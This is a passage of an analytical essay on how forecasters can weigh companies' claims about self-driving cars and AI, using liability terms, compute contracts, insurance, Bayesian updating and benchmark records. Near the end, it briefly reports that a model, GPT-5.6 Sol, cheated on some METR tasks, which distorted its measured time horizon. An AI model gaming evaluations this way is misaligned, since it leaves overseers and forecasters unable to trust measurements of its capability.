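A carmaker that offers to pay for crashes caused by its self-driving software probably expects them to be rare enough that it will still make money. In a hypothetical example, the maker earns $1,200 a year from each subscriber to the software, each car drives 10,000 miles a year on it, and a serious crash costs $5 million. If the software causes one such crash every 100 million miles, paying for them costs the maker $500 per car per year. If it causes one every 10 million miles, the cost is $5,000 and the maker loses money. The maker breaks even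 at about one crash every 42 million miles.

Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, a newsletter article from spring 2026, proposes that regulators use liability as a test and refuse a permit to any company that won't accept it in full. The article contrasts Waymo, which accepts liability, with Tesla, which pushes it onto customers, and accuses Mercedes-Benz of only pretending to accept it.

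Mercedes's Drive Pilot was a "Level 3" system, meaning that the car drove itself in certain conditions and the driver could look away but had to take over when asked. In March 2022 journalists reported that Mercedes would accept legal responsibility for crashes while the system was on. The company's own statements were narrower. A spokesperson quoted in Autovista24's *Mercedes-Benz to accept collision liability for autonomous-car technology faults* (2022) said that liability would depend on each case, and that the traditional mix of owner, driver and manufacturer liability still worked well. Mercedes's British arm said that the announcement applied only to Germany, according to IMI's *Why Mercedes-Benz is taking responsibility for its Drive Pilot technology*.

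Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies self-driving car safety, pointed out on his blog, Safe Autonomy (2023), that Mercedes was accepting the responsibility for product defects that the law already imposed on it, and had not agreed to pay for negligent driving by the car. He expected that a driver whose car hit someone would be blamed first and might have to spend more than $1 million on engineers and lawyers to prove a defect.

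The American contract largely supports Koopman. Under Mercedes-Benz USA's *Special Terms and Conditions for Mercedes-Benz DRIVE PILOT Subscription Services* (2024), users could "take their eyes off the road", but had to be ready to take control when prompted "or due to obvious circumstances". The customer's insurance paid first. However, the limits on Mercedes' liability "do not apply in the event of death or personal injury", an important exception that Changing Lanes leaves out. Mercedes had therefore not excluded liability for crashes that killed or injured someone, though it had not promised to pay for them.

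Drive Pilot was also a small risk for Mercedes. In the United States, it worked only in California and Nevada and only up to 40 mph, and slow crashes rarely kill people. Even a full promise to pay would have been evidence mainly of how well the system drives in traffic jams.

Mercedes has since withdrawn it, as Dnistran reported in January 2026 in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. WardsAuto reports that the new S-Class gets a system that the driver must supervise, while Mercedes develops a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph. S&P Global (2026) concluded that early Level 3 systems "work technically but are commercially unsustainable", and noted that Stellantis had shelved one too. If S&P Global is right, the withdrawal is only weak evidence that the technology failed.

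Waymo is the legal operator of its cars in every market, according to Changing Lanes, even in Austin and Atlanta, where Uber manages the fleet. This is a much larger commitment than Mercedes made, but Waymo had little choice. Advocate Magazine's *Preventing a collision with the future* explains that when nobody is in the driver's seat, the operator under California law is whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". That arguably means the company, and a passenger in the back seat would be hard to blame. The informative act was taking the employee out of the car. Liability largely follows from that decision, so a forecaster who counts the two separately is counting the same evidence twice. Accepting liability also doesn't distinguish Waymo from Cruise, which paid between $8 million and $12 million to a pedestrian its car had dragged.

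### Tesla's two sets of terms

Tesla is a more useful case because it offers self-driving software under two sets of terms. Legal experts told The Japan Times (2025) that a driverless taxi service would clearly make Tesla liable for crashes. The company now runs such taxis, though as of spring 2026 it had not disclosed how it insures them.

Customers who subscribe to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" get the opposite arrangement. Tesla tells them that the product "does not make the vehicle autonomous" and that they are "always responsible for the safe operation of the vehicle". In a dispute, Tesla will reimburse at most one monthly payment. The driver was still responsible at all times in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026).

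Musk has kept hinting at more than these terms allow. In late 2025 he said Tesla would let drivers text in some conditions, but CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) noted that Tesla was not accepting liability while they did. A year later he promoted the software as a way to make older people safer. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, pointed out that Tesla's fine print requires the 93-year-old in its advertisement to watch the road.

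Other makers of supervised systems also hold the driver responsible, so Tesla's refusal to pay is weak evidence of whether its software is better or worse than theirs. But Tesla will carry the risk for its own taxis, which it maintains and runs in cities it chose, with staff who can help remotely, and not for customers' cars, which can be driven on any road. That difference is fairly good evidence that Tesla doesn't think customers' cars are ready to drive unsupervised, whatever Musk suggests. Its terms also differ between states. In a February 2026 regulatory filing published by Electrek, Tesla described its California ride service as using its supervised, Level 2 system.

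Electrek reports that Tesla also changed the wording of the sale, adding "Supervised" to the product's name in March 2024 and dropping its promise of unsupervised driving by September 2025. In April 2026 Musk confirmed that cars with an older computer, which Tesla installed until 2023, could not drive unsupervised. He kept forecasting driverless cars throughout this period, so changes in the fine print would have been a better guide for buyers than his speeches.

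Disclaimers don't always protect a company from liability, because crash victims never signed them. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in which a car on Autopilot killed a woman and badly injured a man. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla's terms are therefore evidence of the risks it wants to avoid, but a poor guide to what it will pay.

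### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, its largest early investor, depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. If it did, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced how the terms changed:

| Date | Term |
|---|---|
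| July 2019 | OpenAI will license "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as preferred partner |
| 2023 | AGI means systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion (reported in December 2024) |
| October 2025 | An independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI |
| February 2026 | The companies say the definition and the process are unchanged |
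| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments no longer depend on its technology |

OpenAI's charter had defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A judge would have struggled to apply that definition, which probably explains the $100 billion profit threshold. But the threshold measured profit rather than capability, and it was not a forecast of when AGI would arrive. If several companies built such systems at once and competed on price, perhaps none of them could make $100 billion.

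Until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Someone who thought AGI was decades away could have had the same worry, since OpenAI might announce AGI without having built it. The new agreement requires an expert panel to verify any declaration, and it also gives Microsoft rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including any built after AGI. Those rights are slightly better evidence that Microsoft took seriously the possibility of AGI by 2032, because the panel already protected it against a false declaration.

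OpenAI's concessions are harder to interpret. According to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*, the company needed Microsoft's consent to convert into a more conventional company, and stood to lose up to $10 billion if it didn't complete the conversion by the end of the year. A company that expected AGI in 2027 might still have given up the sole right to declare it in return for that money.

In April 2026 the two companies removed the clause. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have stopped sharing revenue once the panel verified AGI. The share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*.

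The new terms don't show whether OpenAI still expected AGI before 2030. Suppose that OpenAI has $100 billion of revenue in 2029 (an invented figure) and so owes Microsoft $20 billion for that year. If OpenAI had seen a 50% chance that the panel would verify AGI by then, the old clause would have saved it $10 billion on average. At a 5% chance, the saving would have been only $1 billion. OpenAI gave this up in exchange for the cap and the freedom to sell its products through any cloud company. The companies haven't published the cap, so outsiders can't tell whether what OpenAI received was worth more than the clause.

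Microsoft and OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to AGI to want the clause removed. Directions on Microsoft (2026) recounts that Amazon had announced plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Microsoft had hinted it might dispute the deal. Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI would have wanted a partnership of this size to depend on a definition that a court might have to interpret. Microsoft also had less need of the clause's other terms, since the 27% stake it received in October 2025 would gain value if OpenAI built AGI.

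The change makes any future declaration of AGI less informative. Under the October terms, experts would have had to agree with the declaration, and Microsoft would have had a financial reason to object. OpenAI can now announce AGI without any known change in what it owes Microsoft, so the announcement itself would be little evidence that OpenAI had achieved it.

### What sellers of AI services promise

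Most buyers of AI services agree to terms under which the seller guarantees very little. The terms for Tesla Assist, a chatbot that answers questions about Tesla's products, are typical. Tesla provides the chatbot "as is", limits its own liability to $100, and warns that any promises the chatbot makes "are non-binding and should not be relied upon". In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI also offered its services "as is" and limited its liability to $100 or whatever the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater.

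These disclaimers are almost no evidence that the products are bad. Software companies were selling reliable programs "as is" decades before chatbots existed, and wording that nearly every seller uses reveals little about the quality of any one product. Disclaimers also don't always free a company from responsibility. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares.

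Terms that go beyond the standard ones are more informative. In the autumn of 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each offered business customers a copyright indemnity, which is a promise to cover the costs if someone sues the customer claiming that the AI's output infringes copyright. Anthropic followed within months. The promises came with conditions, such as Microsoft's requirement that customers leave its content filters on. The sellers evidently thought that such claims would be rare or that they could win them. But they had little choice once a competitor had made the offer, and the indemnities had no bearing on how capable their models were. The sellers made no comparable general promise to pay for a model's wrong answers.

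Some sellers charge only for completed work, so they lose money when their AI fails. Intercom, a customer-service software company, launched its Fin chatbot in 2023 at 99 cents for each customer question it resolved. If each attempt cost Intercom 30 cents (an invented figure), Fin would need to resolve about 30% of questions to break even. By offering this price, Intercom showed that it expected Fin to resolve more questions than it needed to break even. Salesforce initially charged $2 per conversation for its AI agents whether or not they solved the problem, so its price didn't show how often it expected them to succeed.

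However, the definition of success matters a great deal. Intercom counted a question as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, and some of those customers had presumably given up. Klarna's assistant would have scored well on this measure in 2024, a year before the company decided that its service had got worse.

Insurers have no AI product to promote, so their judgement should be useful. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at the time.

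Insurers worry about many customers making claims at once, so a refusal to cover AI doesn't necessarily mean they consider it too unreliable to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer will almost always pay between 70 and 130 claims, or about $100 million. If all the businesses use the same model and it fails for everyone at once, the average cost is still $100 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. An insurer might refuse the second risk even though the AI is equally reliable in both cases.

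Other insurers have started selling cover for AI errors. Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays for some losses if a chatbot performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. A low premium on a policy like this would be much better evidence of reliability than the seller's marketing, because the insurer has tested the product and loses money if its assessment is wrong. Insurers rarely publish these premiums, though.

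### Binding and optional computing contracts

Amodei's fear of bankruptcy assumes that Anthropic has to pay for computing capacity even if it doesn't use the capacity. Much of the danger would go away if a supplier let Anthropic delay or cancel its purchases.

Contracts differ widely on this. In another invented example, a company considers signing a contract for $100 billion of computing, which would bring in $150 billion if customers want it and nothing if they don't. The table's last column gives the chance of demand above which signing is profitable on average.

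| Form of contract | Loss if demand doesn't come | Chance of demand needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment, used or not | $100 billion | 67% |
| Right to cancel for $40 billion | $40 billion | 44% |
| Option to buy, for a $10 billion fee | $10 billion | 20% |
| Non-binding letter of intent | Nothing | Any |

News reports could describe all four as a "$100 billion computing deal", but only the first would show that the buyer thinks demand is more likely than not.

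Specialist suppliers commonly require fixed payment. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, stated in its March 2025 prospectus that 96% of its 2024 revenue came from committed contracts that were generally "take-or-pay", meaning customers pay for the capacity even if they don't use it.

The reported value of a contract can exceed what the buyer has committed to spend. Some reports put Microsoft's deal with Nebius, an Amsterdam-based supplier, at up to $19.4 billion. According to a September 2025 filing by Nebius, the contract was worth about $17.4 billion through 2031, and would reach $19.4 billion only if Microsoft chose to buy more. Even the $17.4 billion was not guaranteed, because Microsoft could cancel parts of the order if Nebius delivered them late and had no other capacity to offer.

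The gap can be much larger when a company announces a partnership in gigawatts. In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to install six gigawatts of AMD's chips, starting with one gigawatt in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each, in stages, as OpenAI installed more chips and AMD's share price rose. At the highest price target, $600, those shares would be worth $96 billion. That reward might lead OpenAI to buy chips it wouldn't otherwise buy, so its purchases are weaker evidence of how much demand it expects.

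AMD's generous terms may also reflect its weak position as a challenger to Nvidia. A buyer that every supplier wants can get easy cancellation terms even if it is sure it will need the computing, while a start-up may have to accept fixed payments that worry it. Strict terms are therefore evidence of confidence only when the buyer could have got looser ones.

Outsiders seldom see enough of a company's contracts to judge whether they match its claims. Companies listed in the United States have to file their most important contracts, but they can black out commercially sensitive terms, and private companies usually file nothing. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"* reported that OpenAI's 2025 partnerships with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD totaled more than 30 gigawatts, and that much about them was still unclear.

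Later payments can be checked against a contract, such as OpenAI's $250 billion contract for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from its deals with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as Prior reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). The figure for the following quarter was $10 billion, or nearly 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026).

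At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would take just over six years to spend $250 billion. It would probably take longer, because the annual total includes revenue-share payments as well as Azure purchases, and the quarterly figure probably does too. Even so, OpenAI is actually paying large sums, which makes the Azure contract far more credible than most of the announcements. At the end of June, OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion, about three months' worth of payments at that year's average rate. That may be ordinary billing, but if the balance grows faster than OpenAI's purchases, it could be a warning sign, because even a binding contract depends on the buyer's ability to pay.

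## How can a forecaster put the signals together?

A company's words, spending, hiring and contracts rarely all support the same conclusion, so a forecaster who weighs them intuitively can usually find a reason to keep their original opinion. Following a fixed procedure makes that harder, because the forecaster has to decide what would count as evidence before looking for it.

1. Restate the claim so that it can fail. "Robotaxis are about to take off" could become "by 5 December 2027 the company will give 100,000 rides a week in California with no employee in or following the car, according to the state regulator".
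2. Note who gains if people believe the claim, and whether they are about to raise money.
3. List what the company would probably do in the next few months if the claim were true, and what it would do if the claim were false. Only the differences between the lists are useful.
4. Ask who can verify that conduct. It might be a regulator, a customer or a volunteer with a camera, or only the company itself.
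5. Find other explanations for the conduct.
6. Look for independent measurement of the thing claimed.
7. Update the probability, calculating each likelihood ratio with the earlier evidence taken as given.
8. Record the forecast, its date and the reasons for it, so that somebody can score it later.

Restating the claim takes the most care. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, defined a "3X acceleration" of AI progress by the growth of "effective compute". This measure counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Some participants still seemed to interpret the question differently.

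It also helps to choose a test that someone can judge on time. When Greenblatt restated Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI for Redwood Research, he put most weight on whether AI could do AI research unaided, because the company's own employees should find this fairly easy to judge. He expected tests about other jobs to be slower and messier to settle, especially if companies kept their best models private.

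Companies occasionally do part of this work themselves. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy defines the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI a plausible cause. This definition is specific enough to test, but a forecaster would have to replace "imminently" with a date.

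### An invented robotaxi company

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a company will have a large-scale driverless service within a year. The company announces that it will, then removes its safety monitors, then reports growing ride numbers to the regulator. All the figures here are illustrative.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of success | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
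| Starting point | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Announcement | 1.2 | 1.2 to 9 | 12% |
| Removal of safety monitors | 4 | 4.8 to 9 | 35% |
| Growth in regulator-reported rides | 3 | 14.4 to 9 | 62% |

The final figure is right only if growth in rides would be just as informative to someone who already knew the monitors were gone, and it probably wouldn't be. Suppose there are 200 companies at this stage, and within the year 100 will succeed and 100 will fail. The regulator counts all rides, including those with a monitor aboard.

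| What the company has done | Of 100 that will succeed | Of 100 that will fail | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed its monitors | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Reported growing rides | 84 | 28 | 3 |
| Both | 72 | 12 | 6 |

Each signal has the expected ratio when the forecaster looks at it alone. Multiplying the two ratios gives 12, but future successes are only six times as likely as future failures to show both signals. Most companies that remove their monitors go on to report more rides, even if they never reach a large scale. Among companies that have removed them, 90% of future successes and 60% of future failures report growth in rides, so the ratio for that signal is 1.5 rather than 3. The odds become 7.2 to 9, which is a probability of 44%, 18 percentage points lower than the estimate with double counting.

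Signals can overlap completely. For example, a press release, a news story and a passenger's video about the same empty front seat are one piece of evidence, however many people share them.

The result also depends on the starting probability. A forecaster who began at 5% would reach only 27% after the corrected calculation, so it helps to check how often similar companies have succeeded before studying this one.

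### A model the company won't sell

Withholding a model has no single likelihood ratio, because companies do it for very different reasons. Suppose a forecaster initially assigns a 20% chance that an unreleased model is a big leap. The table gives invented figures for how often companies would withhold a model for each reason.

| Real reason for withholding it | Per 100 big leaps | Per 100 ordinary models | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a big leap |
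|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is dangerous | 30 | 3 | 10 | 71% |
| Too little computing power to serve it | 20 | 10 | 2 | 33% |
| Legal trouble | 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| It is unreliable | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Reason unknown | 60 | 38 | 1.6 | 28% |

If the forecaster knows only that the company is withholding the model, the probability rises from 20% to 28%. Learning the real reason could take it as high as 71% or as low as 6%. The forecaster therefore gains more from finding out the reason than from interpreting the delay. The company's own explanation is only weak evidence of the real reason.

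### Comparing the signals

The ratings below are rough judgements, and the details of a particular case can change any of them.

| Signal | Cost if the claim is false | Ease of checking | Main rival explanation | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | Very low if it carries legal warnings | Easy once the date passes, if the wording is precise | The company wants to raise money | Capability, weakly |
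| Edited demonstration | Low | Hard | Chosen attempts or remote control | Capability |
| Removing the human backup | High: accidents and lost permits | Easy on public roads, hard in factories | Remote staff or a following car | Reliability |
| Withholding a model | Lost sales, if it could have served customers | Hard without outside access | Too little computing, or a government request | Risk and capability |
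| Buying computing power | High if the contract binds the buyer | Moderate, through company accounts | Demand for existing products, or fear of rivals | Demand |
| Promising to pay for failures | High if the company could afford to pay | Moderate, since terms are often public | The law already requires it | Reliability |
| Repeat order from an unconnected customer | High for the customer | Moderate | The customer wants to learn or look modern | Reliability and demand |
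| Hiring fewer engineers | High: lost work | Moderate | Shortage of cash | Capability |
| Resigning over safety | Lost pay, whether or not the warning is right | Easy to confirm, hard to interpret | Disagreement with managers about other things | Risk |
| Rides reported to a regulator | Penalties for false reports | Easy | Low fares or a larger service area | Demand and reliability |

The last column helps forecasters avoid using strong evidence for the wrong claim, such as treating a large computing order as evidence of what the next model can do.

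The column of rival explanations also helps a forecaster spot signals that overlap. If a shortage of cash could explain both a hiring freeze and a cancelled data centre, the forecaster shouldn't count them as separate signs that AI is replacing engineers or that the company has lost faith in AI.

### Where the method can go wrong

Real likelihood ratios often come from very few cases. Among the four older American self-driving programmes, public rides without staff had a ratio of 3 for long-term success, but that figure is based on one success and three failures. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples, adds two imaginary companies to each group, one with the signal and one without. The signal then appears in 2 of 3 successes and 2 of 5 failures, which lowers the ratio to about 1.7. With a ratio of 1.7 instead of 4, removing the monitors in the robotaxi example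 would have raised the forecaster's probability from 12% to only about 18%.

Those few cases are also famous. People remember Cruise and GPT-2 because of what happened to them, and forget the programmes that met or missed a target with little publicity. A complete list, such as every company with a permit to test self-driving cars in California, is a better source of ratios than a set of memorable cases.

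Hindsight makes the ratios look more certain than they were. Waymo's slow expansion now seems prudent, but in 2021 a reasonable observer could have taken it as a sign that the cars weren't good enough. The best protection is to write down the ratio before the outcome is known. In a Planned Obsolescence article scoring her forecasts for 2025, Ajeya Cotra recalled having the impression that she had underestimated benchmark progress in earlier years, but she couldn't confirm it because she hadn't registered clear predictions.

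Companies can stage a signal once they know outsiders are looking for it. A forecaster can easily check for this by waiting a month to see whether the conduct continues, but sightings can fall just because fewer people are looking, as the case of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin shows. AI companies can also train their models for a well-known test. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems whose results Anthropic often puts first when it announces a model.

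The absence of a statement or test result is informative only when someone would normally have published one. METR warns readers not to treat its published time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it has limited capacity to test models, so a missing score is very weak evidence that a model is unimpressive.

Forecasters can also be wrong to expect laboratories to withhold results. In a survey at the end of 2024 about the coming year, many participants thought that laboratories would avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, because the scores would attract scrutiny. The median forecast for the best score was 62%, but the best score reached 82%. Epoch AI suggests that the expectation of underreporting partly explains the low forecast.

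### When independent tests should outweigh both

What a company says and does is indirect evidence of what its model can do. A test should usually outweigh it if the test measures the skill in the claim and the testers chose the tasks and had the version of the model that the company described. For a claim about Mythos's hacking ability, that means giving the AI Security Institute's results more weight than Anthropic's description of the model or the company's decision to limit access.

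METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most important recent example. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares it with earlier estimates of how much AI was speeding up progress. Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more in September. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. So Anthropic's estimate appears to have been closer than that of Greenblatt, a careful outsider, though METR's range and Greenblatt's meet at 1.3.

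Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculated what the finding implies about staff productivity. Faster progress overall would need algorithms to improve roughly two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power accounts for the rest. If researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, which brings Cotra's guess for the present to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times. This agreement is a reason to take the staff's estimates more seriously than METR (2026) did in May, when it judged that a similar staff survey was little evidence about overall risk. But Cotra stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

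Outsiders still can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact whatever it wanted, although METR kept the right to disclose whether its findings depended heavily on the redacted material. The assessment is therefore far better evidence than a company's own report, but weaker than a test whose data anyone can download.

Tests become less reliable when models approach the tests' limits. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated on some tasks. Its measured time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

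The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR hired.

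A good test can also measure the wrong thing for the forecaster's purpose. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark extrapolations with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. For 1 September, the extrapolation implied that the best models could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (roughly 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (roughly 9 minutes). When Naam compared the same models, the gaps were still 33-fold and 41-fold.

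Some of the gap may come from employees giving agents tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. The gap is still too large to ignore, and neither company has an obvious reason to make its models look bad. The usage data should outweigh the benchmark in forecasting how much ordinary work AI will take over next year, but the benchmark remains the better guide to whether a model can do a well-defined coding task. Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's newer tests, which fits this distinction.

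### How accurate have forecasters been?

A forecaster can also compare a company's claim with what other forecasters expect, provided they have a record to judge them by. The survey that included Cybench asked 421 people, many of them early in AI careers, to predict the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what happened:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard mathematics problems (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
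| Software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking problems (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The crowd did well on most of the tests but badly on revenue. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the revenue error. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure, growth at the top of the range many respondents expected would have given only $19.2 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, was also much too low on revenue. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, came closer on revenue. According to its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the project forecast $18 billion for OpenAI, which reached about $20 billion, but AI's contribution to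 research was behind the project's schedule.

In 2026, forecasts of test results have been too low. Between 20 April and 11 May, a panel of experts predicted how long a task AI could do with 80% success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives their median as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced that model before the survey opened, so the panellists had some reason to expect a jump.

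Cotra's forecast for 2026 had a similar problem, despite a sensible range. In January she predicted that the 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be above about 40 hours. By March she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her guess was more than 100 hours.

It isn't clear whose forecasts deserve most weight. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records on many kinds of questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that they did about as well as subject experts on 38 questions, some of them about AI, that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In an older experiment, from 2021 to 2023, superforecasters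 underestimated AI by the widest margin, while machine learning researchers improved in the second year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) draws on that experiment to recommend regular contests on questions that resolve within 6 to 24 months.

These records suggest raising a typical expert forecast of a test score slightly, but not by a fixed amount, since the survey forecast for 2025 was too high on software problems. They don't give a forecaster reason to believe a company's forecast about wide use, which depends on much besides test scores. AI systems can provide another opinion. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that the best systems now forecast about as accurately as the median of superforecasters' forecasts. A forecaster who asks an AI company's model about that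 company's prospects should probably ask a rival's model too.

A simple way to record a forecast is to make a bet. In 2010 the journalist Timothy B. Lee bet a friend, Ryan Avent, about the future of self-driving cars. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that he won the bet when it came due in March 2026, and that he and Avent recorded a discussion of what they had got right and wrong. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to enter predictions in a survey for later scoring.

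A common way to grade such predictions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the robotaxi company fails, the forecaster who double counted and said 62% scores 0.38, and the one who said 44% scores 0.19. If it succeeds, the forecaster who said 62% does better, with 0.14 against 0.31. One result therefore can't show who used the better method. Over many companies for which 44% was the right probability, the forecaster who said 44% would average 0.25 and the one who said 62% would average 0.28. Someone comparing them would need dozens of recorded forecasts to notice a difference that small.
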